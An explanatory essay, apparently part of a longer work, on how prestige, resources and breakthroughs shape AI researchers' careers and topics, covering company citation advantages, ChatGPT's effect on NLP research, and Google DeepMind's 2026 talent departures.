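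Acceptance may also change what authors do. A student whose first paper gets in may decide to stay in research, or apply for jobs they would not have tried for after a rejection. The data include the jobs people held, but not their applications or the offers they turned down, so this effect cannot be separated from employers' preferences.

The study compares researchers who have more prestige with researchers who have less, but the companies' prestige is the same for both groups, so the study does not show that esteem draws researchers to famous companies. An author who joined Microsoft after an acceptance may have wanted its pay, its computers or its reputation, and may have wanted them just as much before the acceptance. The study also groups the six companies together, so it cannot show whether the more admired ones gained more. OpenAI is not among the six, so someone who joined it would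 not count as moving to a top firm.

An accepted paper is also far more common than a headline breakthrough. ICLR accepted 5,355 papers in 2026, or 27.4% of valid submissions (ICLR, 2026), up from 3,704 the year before, according to its 2026 fact sheet. An ICLR paper raises the chance of getting one kind of job by a few percentage points, whereas AlexNet led companies to bid against each other for three people. Scaling up the effect of an ordinary paper cannot give the effect of a breakthrough, because a breakthrough also changes what the public thinks of the company and what investors will fund.

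### Why company papers get more citations

Merton's Matthew effect could also benefit researchers who join a famous company. Yue (2023), in *I, Google*, gives a possible example. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues at Google wrote a paper on distillation, a way to train a small neural network to imitate a larger one. A conference rejected the paper and they never formally published it, but by May 2023 it had over 14,000 citations. Researchers at Cornell University had developed the idea nearly a decade earlier. Yue credits Google's data and computers, which let Hinton's team show that distillation worked on neural networks at a large scale. The paper may also have drawn more attention because it came from Hinton and Google.

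At top AI conferences, papers with company involvement averaged 115 citations within five years, and papers without it averaged 38. Companies might hire better researchers, choose more popular topics or provide better resources. To separate these explanations, Yue studied 3,965 researchers who worked for a university and a company at the same time. He compared the papers each person wrote with a university team and with a company team in the same year, much as Scott Stern compared job offers to the same biologist. In simplified form, the calculation is:

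*citations* = *β* × *company share* + *researcher-and-year effect* + *other controls*

The company share ranges from 0, when all of a paper's authors list only universities, to 1, when they all list only companies. The researcher-and-year effect accounts for a person's talent, general interests and current form. The controls cover the university and the experience of the co-authors. *β* is the remaining difference associated with company involvement.

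Joelle Pineau, for example, worked for both McGill University and Facebook. In 2018 she wrote with industry colleagues about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. She wrote with university colleagues about topics including cancer treatment in mice and a smart wheelchair. Such papers have different audiences, so Yue divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year.

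The gap fell from 202% to between 12% and 44%, depending on the statistical method, so most of it seems to come from which researchers work with companies. The same researcher's papers were also about half as likely to be in medicine when written with a company team.

Yue argues that the remaining advantage comes mainly from resources. With company involvement, a paper's chance of being among the 5% most cited rose by more than half. The advantage was larger at companies that published more papers that year, which Yue uses as a measure of research resources. But companies that publish a lot are also better known, so the same pattern could appear if readers paid more attention to famous names. Yue notes that people in AI see company involvement as "a mark of prestige", but he does not test prestige as an alternative explanation.

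Researchers also choose which team to take each idea to. Someone with a promising idea that needs thousands of chips will probably take it to the company. Yue therefore calls the result a conditional correlation rather than a measured effect of company involvement.

*Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) compared citations for about 77,000 AI papers published from 2012 onwards, but didn't follow individual researchers. Papers with only company authors averaged 83.6 citations, almost five times as many as papers with only university authors. Papers with both averaged 70.

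Google accounts for much of the gap in average citations between company and university papers. Without Google's papers, the company average fell to 41.3, and without the three companies that published most, it fell to 24.3, still above the universities' 17.2. A few highly cited papers also raise the average. In a smaller sample from five major conferences, company papers averaged 80 citations and university papers 24, but the median was 5 for both. If a company's name reliably attracted readers, its typical paper should have been cited more than a typical university paper.

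Company, university and joint papers had nearly the same average for 2012, the year of AlexNet, but company and joint papers were ahead from 2013. Companies became more famous in AI during those years, which might explain the gap, but they also hired leading researchers and bought more chips. In electrical engineering, Färber and Tampakis found no clear difference between company and university papers, so companies do not have an advantage in every technical field.

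Company papers in AI also got more attention in news stories, blogs and social media. They averaged 28.6 on an index of online attention, compared with 12.0 for university papers, although the median was again the same. Färber and Tampakis suggest that companies have greater impact because of their talent, computing power and exclusive data, but they do not test these explanations or consider publicity as a separate cause.

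Papers funded by companies tend to be cited more, even though their authors may work elsewhere. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded ones. Industry-funded papers also cited one another slightly more than other papers did, which could slightly raise their citation counts.

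A highly cited paper does not necessarily change the direction of research. *Visibility Is Not Disruption*, a guest post on a University of Hong Kong blog, estimated that 19.3% of industry papers and 9.4% of academic papers were among the most cited tenth for their year. Academic papers led by 10.3% to 7.8% on disruption, a measure that is high when later papers cite a paper without also citing the work it built on. Even by citations, papers by university authors alone have made up a stable majority of the 100 most cited machine-learning papers since 2010, according to CSET's *Comparing Corporate and University Publication Activity in AI/ML*.

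A better test of the effect of the company's name would track papers that researchers finished before they joined. The company's computers could not have improved those papers. If the papers gained more citations after the move than similar papers by researchers who stayed where they were, the new employer's prestige would be a likely cause.

### Recognition after joining a company

People who join a top firm also publish less. Miserocchi and colleagues found that, five years after the move, people at top firms were publishing 57% fewer papers a year relative to those who had moved into tenure-track jobs. The drop was 46% in AI and about 65% in the rest of computer science. The Census payroll study found a similar drop among academics who left for industry.

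Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that about 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 other computer science papers go unwritten or unpublished each year as a result. The estimate is too high if people had temporarily published more to attract a job offer, and too low if their output would otherwise have kept growing. The missing papers include work on security and robotics, and Miserocchi and colleagues worry that fewer independent researchers will be left in those fields to check whether systems are safe and reliable.

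Researchers who move to companies get more citations per paper, but not enough to make up for publishing less. Someone who published 57% fewer papers and got 12% to 44% more citations for each would end up with 38% to 52% fewer citations in total, though this is a rough estimate because the two figures come from different groups of people. However, those who joined top firms became about 50% more likely to publish highly cited AI work in a given year, from a base of under 1%. Moving to a company therefore looks like a poor way to build a long list of well-cited papers, but it may suit someone who would rather have one famous result.

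## How ChatGPT changed what language researchers work on

A breakthrough can change what researchers study without changing their employer. This happened in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers can handle human language. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, one chatbot could do many of the tasks that NLP researchers had been building separate programs for.

### Language research before ChatGPT

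NLP dates from the 1940s, and by the 2010s researchers had divided it into many separate tasks. Some worked on translation, and others on parsing (finding the grammatical structure of a sentence) or picking out the names of people and places. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, worked mainly on sentiment classification, or deciding whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative emotion. Researchers compared their programs on shared tests called benchmarks, and a typical paper reported a slightly higher score on one of them.

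Language models, which learn by predicting words in huge amounts of text, took over these tasks in stages. In October 2018, Google released BERT, a transformer that researchers could adapt to a particular task by training it further on examples. It soon broke records on many benchmarks. In June 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, which was more than 100 times the size of the company's previous model. It often needed no further training, because a user could explain a new task to it in a few lines of English. ChatGPT then made this kind of model available to the public.

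### What researchers remember

Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers for an oral history of these years. Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania got early access to GPT-3 and tried it on his recent students' dissertation topics. He thought he could now reproduce five years of a student's work in a month. Potts gave GPT-3 logic questions that he expected it to fail, hoping to show his group that it had only memorised its answers, but he had to admit that he was wrong.

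ChatGPT's release shocked many language researchers. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, said that many of the problems researchers were working on "just disappeared" in a day. A week after the release, people at EMNLP, one of the main conferences on natural language processing, were asking whether it would be the last one. Thomas McCoy, a linguist at Yale, said that a rival's work often makes one project pointless, but ChatGPT had done this to entire types of research.

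Doctoral students had the most to lose. Many who were well into their dissertations had to change direction, and some formed support groups. Liam Dugan, then a student at the University of Pennsylvania, knew nobody who quit, though some became cynical or stopped trying very hard.

These accounts come from 19 people recalling events two or more years later, and people can remember a gradual change as a sudden one. The number of papers on some of the old tasks had been falling for years.

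### What the counts show

*Drift Inspector* (Karimov, Ostarkov and colleagues, 2026) measured how the topics of EMNLP papers changed from 2020 to 2025. It used a language model to identify what each paper's abstract claimed to contribute, so a paper that only mentioned parsing did not count as a parsing paper. Parsing papers fell from 5.1% of the total in 2020 to 1.6% in 2022 and 0.1% in 2025. About 70% of that fall had happened by the 2022 conference, which took place too soon after ChatGPT's release for the chatbot to have affected its papers. Work on reasoning and work that combines language with images or other media both grew over the six years.

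In *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research*, Movva, Balachandar and colleagues (2023) studied language model research in the first months after ChatGPT. They started with 418,000 computer science and statistics papers posted on arXiv, a website for sharing papers, between January 2018 and early September 2023. A search for terms such as "language model", "BERT" and "ChatGPT" matched 16,979 of them.

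| | Before 2023 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model papers, as a share of arXiv's language category | 29% | 55% |
| Language-model papers, as a share of its computers and society category | 0.8% | 16% |
| Applications of ChatGPT and similar models, as a share of language-model papers | 0.9% | 7% |
| First authors of language-model papers with no earlier NLP paper | 41% | 50% |
| Last authors (usually the senior researcher) with no earlier NLP paper | 29% | 39% |
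| Share of language-model papers from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta | 19.3% | 13.0% |

The earlier author figures cover only 2022. Of the first authors who were new to NLP in 2023, 57% had already published in another field. About half of the newcomers' earlier papers were in computer vision or machine learning. The newcomers were also more likely than experienced NLP authors to have worked on software engineering, robotics or security. They mostly applied language models to problems in their home fields, while experienced NLP authors wrote more about improving, understanding and evaluating the models.

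The study provides stronger evidence that outsiders entered the field than that NLP researchers changed topics. It also covers only about nine months after ChatGPT's release, and its search terms include BERT, so many of the older papers it counts are about an earlier generation of models.

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) tracked the topics of papers accepted at five leading AI conferences up to 2025. Papers with "language model" in their keywords rose from 944 in 2023 (about 8% of all papers) to 3,720 in 2025 (19%). At ACL, the best-known NLP conference, papers labelled "large language models" rose from 5 in 2022 to 447 in 2025. Part of that rise is a change of name, because "large language models" replaced the earlier label "pre-trained language models", which had peaked in 2021.

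The number of machine translation papers at ACL peaked at 64 in 2019 and has stayed roughly flat since 2022. The conference nearly tripled in size between 2022 and 2025, so translation's share of papers fell by well over half. The number of papers on several older tasks, including working out which words in a text refer to the same thing, stopped growing or fell. Newer topics grew quickly. Papers on reasoning, for example, rose from 47 to 216 across the five conferences between 2024 and 2025.

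### Why researchers switched

Researchers might have switched to language models because the models worked better, because reviewers and employers rewarded the switch, or because their old projects had become pointless. Only the second reason involves prestige, which is hard to separate from pay and job security.

Potts and Callison-Burch illustrate the first reason, since they changed their minds after testing GPT-3 themselves. The reputation of the transformer's inventors at Google had not been enough to persuade people earlier. In 2017, McCoy's research team dismissed the transformer as "a flash in the pan". The newcomers in Movva and colleagues' data also fit this explanation, because a tool that works is useful to someone in robotics or security whether or not they admire its makers.

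Performance alone probably doesn't explain the rush. GPT-3 had already astonished specialists in 2020, yet Khanbayov and Kurban found fewer than 340 language-model papers a year at the five conferences through 2022. The publicity around ChatGPT may have made the difference. Easier access may have helped too, since researchers had to pay to use GPT-3 and OpenAI kept its code private. Sam Bowman, then at New York University and later at Anthropic, recalled that colleagues frowned on papers mainly about GPT-3 for those reasons. For a time, then, wanting the respect of other NLP researchers discouraged people from studying the most impressive model in their field.

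Evidence about rewards comes from *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023), which draws on 26 interviews with NLP researchers held between November 2022 and May 2023. The interviewees described a cycle that had repeated several times since the 1980s. After an important paper, many people rush to apply its method to task after task. When the easy results run out, they look for the method's flaws and for alternatives, until someone finds the next method.

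Most interviewees had a low opinion of the early rush because they considered the work easy and obvious. Yet one joked that their own papers of this kind would come first if you sorted their publications by citations. Following a breakthrough can therefore bring a researcher citations without much respect from close colleagues. Some also thought reviewers favoured the current method, and one said bad reviews for an unconventional paper are "fatal these days". Anna Rogers, who was a young postdoctoral researcher when BERT came out, told Quanta that her group decided it had to work on BERT because that was the trend.

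In *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, Jurgens (2026) followed 4,181 established NLP authors. NLP conferences and journals published nearly 80% of their papers in 2020 but 63% in 2025, while the share at general machine-learning venues, such as ICLR and NeurIPS, rose from about 4% in 2015 to 31% in 2025. To measure one reward for publishing at these venues, Jurgens compared citations of papers there with those of NLP-venue papers on similar subjects from the same year. The machine-learning papers had about 75% more citations. When he compared papers by the same author, the gap was 118%, so it isn't simply due to better-known people publishing there.

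Authors may send their best work to machine-learning conferences, which would make the reward look larger than it is. Jurgens estimates that 58% of the gain at machine-learning venues came from authors submitting work on the same topics to different venues, and the rest from changes of topic. Changes of topic mattered more in the decline at NLP venues. The most cited authors moved away from NLP venues least, perhaps because they had less to gain from a new audience.

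Employers sometimes gave researchers little choice. Nazneen Rajani worked at Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models and software. Shortly after ChatGPT's release, her manager told her the company had fired some of its research team and that everyone else would work on one of two stages of training language models. He advised her to pick one if she wanted to stay. She later wrote what she called the recipe book for an open version of ChatGPT, which helped her raise money for her own company.

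Public attention also affected academics. McCoy said people now treat any professor whose work is close to AI as an AI specialist. He was glad to do such influential work, but he would most enjoy studying grammar and human thought. Ellie Pavlick, of Brown University and Google DeepMind, said researchers now often choose paper titles to attract journalists and technology enthusiasts rather than professors.

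The third reason, that old projects had lost their point, best explains parsing's decline. Parsing was usually a step towards something else, and one of Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees remarked that nobody ever went to a website to run a parser. Once a single model could go straight from a question to an answer, fewer people needed that step. Most of the decline came before ChatGPT was famous, so ChatGPT's prestige cannot have caused most of it. Potts said that the whole field now concentrates on generating language, and that the questions about sentiment he used to study have become peripheral. Rogers, however, saw no reason to despair, because she did not think anyone had solved language.

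### Whether the field has become too narrow

Several people Gururaja and colleagues interviewed worried that researchers were abandoning all but one approach. In 2021, 46.7% of the papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP research, cited BERT. Only two other papers had ever been cited by at least 20% of a year's papers. Shared software narrowed the field further, because researchers who used the standard tools could start quickly, while those with unusual ideas had to build much more from scratch.

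The largest measurement comes from *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026), which covers computer science as a whole. The researchers took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract of 7.2 million papers published between 1990 and 2025, then calculated the Gini coefficient of keyword frequencies for each year. The coefficient is 0 if every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 if a few dominate. It stayed near 0.26 until 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, and then rose to 0.33 within eight years.

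Lu and colleagues also recorded 919,000 moves by researchers from one main area to another. About 54% of these were into AI, and the other 46% include every move out of it, so AI gained more people than it lost. These figures cover all 36 years, not just the period since ChatGPT. The researchers most likely to move were in mid-career and had published more than about four-fifths of their colleagues had, so they were leaving subjects in which they already had some standing.

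Lu and colleagues worry that the next breakthrough may depend on ideas that few people now study. If every researcher had followed fashion before 2012, there might have been nobody to build AlexNet. To test whether such ideas are running out, the team counted each noun that appeared in at least ten abstracts a year for two consecutive years as an idea. New ideas surged after AlexNet and again after the transformer, then became scarcer, and the number in use fell more steeply after the transformer. Nouns are a crude measure, though, because researchers can discover a great deal without new words. Lu and colleagues also say that the period since 2022 is too short for a firm conclusion about large language models.

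Other measurements give different dates for the start of the narrowing. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, compared the words and technical terms in pairs of papers from 2015 to 2025. Computer science papers grew steadily more alike from 2015, though slightly more slowly after 2021. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) found that the diversity of topics within AI increased after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. The narrowing was therefore already under way before ChatGPT, at least in computer science as a whole. None of these three studies measures NLP separately.

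The argument for concentrating on what works is that it is efficient. If one method does well on almost every task, researchers who adopt it will probably achieve more than those who hold out. Some of Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees thought the early rush was useful because it showed where a method worked and where it failed. Common tools had also cut the time a new student needed to get started from about six months to a few weeks. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn saw convergence on a shared approach as the normal state of a science. Lu and colleagues accept that convergence can be efficient, but argue that a field can pursue its best method and still keep enough variety to produce a successor. They consider that variety worth protecting because nobody can tell in advance which idea will matter.

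Heavy concentration is not a mistake in itself, because the best division of researchers may still put most of them on one method, as with Kitcher's chemists. To know whether computer science has become too concentrated, someone would have to estimate how likely the neglected ideas are to succeed, which a Gini coefficient doesn't measure. The degree of concentration also depends on whether one counts methods or subjects. In 2023 researchers were converging on one kind of model while using it to study a much wider range of subjects, including education, law and ethics.

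### Research that needs little computing power

Few universities can afford to train a leading language model. Beltagy compared such models to the Large Hadron Collider, which physicists share because no single laboratory could build one. His institute had more resources than most academic groups and responded to ChatGPT by building OLMo, a fully open model released in 2024. Most academics instead turned to questions they could study with models others had trained. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria said this made the field both easier and harder to enter, because anyone can probe a model's behaviour, but looking inside one takes a lot of computing power.

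Movva and colleagues found a clear division of labour by 2023. Papers by academics alone were three times as likely as papers by companies alone to apply models to new tasks or test them on benchmarks. Company-only papers were two to three times as likely to be about methods, especially ways to make models more efficient. Academics could still earn recognition for cheaper work such as evaluation. Among the 50 most cited papers of 2023, 17 evaluated existing models, and 12 of those had an academic author. Of the 23 that presented new models, 19 had a company author. The study did not follow individuals, so it can't show how many academics had given up more expensive research and how many had always preferred evaluation.

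Much of the cheaper work is about finding things that models cannot do. According to *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of research on the limitations of large language models, the number of such papers rose sharply from 2023, and 58.7% of them were in arXiv's language category. This work is not always welcome. In late 2023 Yejin Choi, now at Stanford, showed that OpenAI's latest models became very bad at multiplication when the numbers had three or four digits. Some people reacted as if she had "hurt their baby". She continued to study the models' limits in 2024, but did not want to be known only for finding fault, and by 2025 she was thinking about other problems.

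Others doubted that testing a company's model was research. Rogers considered making another benchmark for GPT-3 and decided it would amount to free product testing. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India became more interested in models that understand local culture after people in India tried just translating the output of English-language systems. Julian Michael had worked on benchmarks as a doctoral student. As papers on AI safety became more common after 2023, he moved into AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

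Academics can also use large computers by working with a company, and 55% of the company papers in Movva and colleagues' data had an academic partner. These joint papers covered much the same topics as the companies' own papers and left out many that academics chose on their own, such as bias and misinformation. Movva and colleagues suggest this is because many of the academic partners were doctoral students on company internships, where the company's priorities may count for more.

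## Google DeepMind after AlphaGo and AlphaFold

Google DeepMind produced two of the most celebrated results in AI, AlphaGo and AlphaFold, and two of its researchers shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold. That prestige was not enough to keep several of its best-known people, who by August 2026 had left to join rivals or start their own companies.

### Two famous results

DeepMind began in London in 2010 and hired from Britain's top universities, as Smith recounts in *Why top AI talent is leaving Google's DeepMind* (2023). It specialised in reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. Google bought the company in 2014. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four of five games of Go against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. Google wrote that public attention had "exceeded even our wildest imaginations".

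AlphaFold solved the problem of predicting the shape a protein folds into. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and its shape determines what it does. Finding one shape by experiment can take years and cost $100,000 or more. Since 1994, research groups have tested prediction programs every two years in a contest called CASP, using shapes that experimenters have found but not yet published. A score of 90 out of 100 is about as accurate as an experiment. Hill and Stein (2026) report in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that the winners' average score rarely passed 40 up to 2016. The first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored nearly 90 in 2020.

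DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code in July 2021, along with 365,000 predicted structures that anyone could download. A year later the collection covered more than 200 million proteins. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and John Jumper, who co-led the work, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

### Rivals and recruits

When DeepMind's first AlphaFold competed in the 2018 protein prediction contest, academics who had spent their careers on the problem felt a "broad sense of existential angst", according to AlQuraishi (2018) in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*. He had entered a program of his own. He thought an academic group with the same result would not have made the same headlines. The field had improved about as much between the previous two contests, and the press had hardly noticed. By this account, DeepMind's existing fame brought it extra credit, as Merton's Matthew effect would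 predict. AlQuraishi still considered the result exceptional, because the winner had rarely been so far ahead of the runner-up.

AlQuraishi expected the most ambitious protein researchers to start looking for jobs at DeepMind instead of at drug companies. There is little direct evidence that they did. In 2022–23, DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced-engineering hires that the data company Zeki tracked in its home region of Europe, the Middle East and Africa. But besides its prestige, DeepMind had Google's money and computers, and it faced less competition than it does now. The French AI company Mistral, for example, started only in 2023.

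Former staff remember the type of work as the main attraction. One engineer told Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab. AlphaGo and AlphaFold had given DeepMind that image. Some recruits may have been drawn by prestige, because they admired the results, but others may have taken the results as evidence that DeepMind would pay for years of research with no product in sight.

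AlphaFold also changed hiring at universities. Cavalli's *Responding to Advances in AI* studied academic labs that competed in CASP, the protein structure prediction competition. After 2018, labs whose leaders specialised in structure prediction grew and hired more computer scientists, while labs with generalist leaders shrank. The specialists seem to have responded more to evidence that machine learning was the way to win than to AlphaFold's fame.

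### What structural biologists studied next

If prestige attracts researchers to a topic, AlphaFold 2 should have drawn structural biologists away from experiments and towards prediction. The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group, carried out the largest study of its effects with Google DeepMind's support. The group's *Impacts of AI in Science* states that the group kept full control of the methods, analysis and report. Google DeepMind (2025) has since cited the study as an "independent analysis".

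Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, compared researchers whose papers built on AlphaFold 2 with other structural biologists. Those who built on it submitted experimental structures at a 45–49% higher rate, and the proteins were less similar to known ones. They published only 2.5% more papers, but papers building on AlphaFold 2 got 28.9% more citations. The study treats citing AlphaFold 2 as a sign of using it, which overstates the number of users. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson also warn that they could not fully rule out a selection effect, since productive researchers may have adopted the tool sooner.

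Hill and Stein counted all the protein structures that researchers submitted to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, and found almost no change in the rate of submissions after AlphaFold 2. This is compatible with a large productivity gain among the researchers who used the tool. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) found that 20.5% of the structures submitted in 2024 came with papers citing AlphaFold 2. Even if the tool made those researchers 45% more productive, the total would have risen by only about 7%, which would be easy to miss.

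More than 60% of the structures submitted near the end of Hill and Stein's period used data collected after AlphaFold's release, so the experimenters were not just finishing old projects. They may have continued because people prefer the work they trained for, or because predictions cannot replace experiments. Predictions usually show a protein in its default shape, while biologists often need to know how it changes when a drug attaches to it. Many experimenters used AlphaFold's predictions as starting points for working out shapes from their own data.

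Researchers' choice of proteins changed after AlphaFold. Hill and Stein followed 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024 and found that basic research on those with no experimental structure before July 2021 grew by 15–40% relative to research on those that already had one. This comparison helps separate the effect of AlphaFold's usefulness from the effect of its fame. A general rush into a newly famous subject should have increased research on both groups, but AlphaFold gave researchers much more new information about the proteins that had no structure.

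Economists and biologists disagree about whether experimenters also began studying less familiar proteins. Sun and colleagues counted a structure as novel if no one had submitted a structure of a similar protein more than a year earlier. The share of novel structures had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but stopped falling after AlphaFold 2. By late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the earlier trend. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) compared proteins by how much of their shape AlphaFold 2 predicted confidently. Submissions rose by 41% for proteins whose entire shape was predicted confidently, but the increase came from further work on proteins that already had a structure. Submissions of first structures did not increase, and more of them were for close relatives of solved proteins.

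Part of the disagreement comes from the methods. Sun and colleagues looked at a trend across the whole field, while Mohnen and Gans compared well-predicted proteins with poorly predicted ones, so any change common to both groups would cancel out. In both studies, however, researchers' choices depended on where AlphaFold's predictions were good. This suggests they were responding to a useful tool, and they would probably have done the same if its makers had been unknown.

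### The 2026 hiring figures

Zeki's figures, which Nolan reported in August 2026, cover 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies, excluding managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff. Zeki sells such data, so it benefits from attention to its findings. It relies on public information such as online profiles, which people may update late or never. Google DeepMind did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

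DeepMind made 18.6% of hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2025–26, down from 49% three years earlier, the steepest regional fall Zeki recorded for a major AI lab. A rough calculation suggests that about three-quarters of the fall came from other employers hiring more, and the rest from DeepMind hiring less. Zeki estimates that hiring across the industry has grown by 23% a year since 2022. If hiring in the region had grown at that rate for three years while DeepMind hired the same number of people each year, DeepMind's share would have dropped to about 26%.

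Zeki also calculated an arrivals-to-departures ratio, the number of people a company hires for each person who leaves.

| Company | Period | Arrivals per departure | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Second quarter of 2023 | About 12 | |
| Google DeepMind | Third quarter of 2026 | About 2 | 27% |
| Meta | 2025 | 3 | |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 5.7 | 97% |
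| Anthropic | 2025 | 22 | 152% |

The companies' ratios are hard to compare directly. DeepMind's latest figure covers part of one quarter of 2026, while the others cover 2025. Faster growth also raises the ratio of hires to departures, even when companies are equally good at keeping people. A company that starts the year with 100 people and loses 10 must hire 37 to match DeepMind's 27% growth, which gives a ratio of 3.7. It must hire 107 to match OpenAI's growth, for a ratio of 10.7, and 162 to match Anthropic's, for a ratio of 16.2.

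OpenAI's actual ratio was well below 10.7, which suggests that more than a tenth of its researchers and engineers left in 2025. Anthropic's ratio was above 16.2, so it probably lost less than a tenth of its own. Anthropic's lead therefore doesn't seem to be due to its growth alone, although Zeki's growth rates may not match each company's growth in 2025.

DeepMind's starting ratio of 12 to 1 may also be too high. In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Some Brain researchers would then have changed the employer on their profiles, and if Zeki counted them as hires, they would have inflated the ratio for that quarter. Nolan does not report how Zeki handled the merger. The fall to 2 to 1 could come from more departures, less hiring or both, and DeepMind was still gaining staff in 2026.

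Of those who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Specialists in large language models and multimodal systems, which combine text with images or other media, made up 19.2% of leavers and 15.6% of joiners. This reduced their share of DeepMind's staff, which Nolan calls a net loss. Their number would still have grown, because two people joined for every one who left, so DeepMind would have gained about 31 such specialists for every 19 it lost. DeepMind increased its share of people in robotics and in machine learning for science.

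By Zeki's count, 13 of the AlphaFold 2 paper's 29 authors have left. That is about 11% of the remaining authors a year if the departures were spread evenly over the five years since publication. That rate would be remarkable only if colleagues who joined at the same time stayed much longer, and Zeki's published figures do not include that comparison.

### Four prominent departures

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, left Google DeepMind after nearly 13 years and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London in 2026. The company focuses on reinforcement learning, his longstanding speciality, instead of language models. It raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round at a valuation of $5.1 billion. Silver's reputation must have helped, because investors had no product to judge. His choice of research also suggests that he left partly because Google DeepMind was concentrating on its Gemini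 language models.

Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper, has left Google twice. After leaving the first time, he co-founded the chatbot company Character.AI. Google paid over $2 billion to hire him back with part of his team, and he became a co-leader of Gemini. In June 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), which gives no reason from him. Gentic.news reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called him one of the people he had most wanted to work with since the company's early days. Shazeer's history shows how much companies would pay to hire a researcher known for a breakthrough, but the payment kept him at Google for less than two years.

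Within two days of Shazeer's announcement, Jumper announced that he was leaving DeepMind after nearly nine years to join Anthropic. In his post, as Lacsina reported in *The AI talent war just escalated* (2026), he called DeepMind a "special place" and mentioned a short break before his new job, but he did not explain his choice. Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him to Anthropic.

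Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August after 27 years. He founded Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, all senior Google researchers. Google will invest in the start-up, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), so Dean did not simply leave for a competitor. On the same day, Hassabis gave up daily control of DeepMind to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

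None of these four has publicly explained their move in the accounts above. Alex Turner, who worked on DeepMind's AI safety team for more than two years, said publicly that he resigned in June over Google's agreement to let the US Defense Department use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, as Nolan reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026). He had argued against the agreement inside the company for months, and over 580 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to reconsider it. OpenAI made a similar agreement and Anthropic refused to, so people who shared Turner's objection had a reason to prefer Anthropic that was unrelated to its prestige.

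### Why researchers left

DeepMind's limits on publishing may be one reason its hiring deteriorated. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had introduced tougher internal reviews and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Researchers found it harder to publish work that revealed valuable techniques or weaknesses in Google's products. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, noted that the decline in hiring came over the same period, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions.

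If some scientists accept lower pay for the freedom to publish, as Scott Stern's study of biologists suggested, an employer that restricts publication must pay them more or expect to lose some. But researchers began leaving DeepMind too early for its 2025 publication rules to be the main cause. In November 2023, Smith was already writing about top researchers leaving, and Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left to found Reflection AI in 2024. DeepMind had not always been open before 2025, either. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), AlQuraishi complained that the company's presentation of AlphaFold 2 contained almost no detail, although it published the method and code the following year.

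The leavers' destinations also don't fit well with the idea that they left mainly to publish. At least 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, which compete with Google and have similar commercial reasons to keep their methods secret. Someone who wanted mainly to publish would have had more reason to choose a university.

The shift to products probably mattered more to people who had joined for long-term science. The engineer who described the old DeepMind as a research lab said staff were suddenly "asked to build products for Google". In the year to July 2026, the company moved most of the AlphaFold 2 paper's authors to other projects, according to a Financial Times report that Nolan cites. Some went to Gemini and others to scientific work such as genomics and nuclear fusion. Hurd has also seen an unusual number of research-minded people leave to start companies, taking friends with them.

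Language-model specialists were overrepresented among those who left, and money and the chance to work on a stronger model are more likely reasons than dislike of Gemini. Their work was what Google most wanted, and many could do much the same work at a rival.

Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing for initial public offerings (IPOs), and employees who received shares beforehand could make a lot of money if the price rose. Google's shares already traded publicly, so they offered less chance of a sudden gain. One DeepMind employee told Nolan there was "a lot of just hopping over to pre-IPO labs". Google gave some staff large retention bonuses. Meta, the second most common destination, had been publicly traded for years but was making researchers very large cash offers, which supports a broader explanation based on pay.

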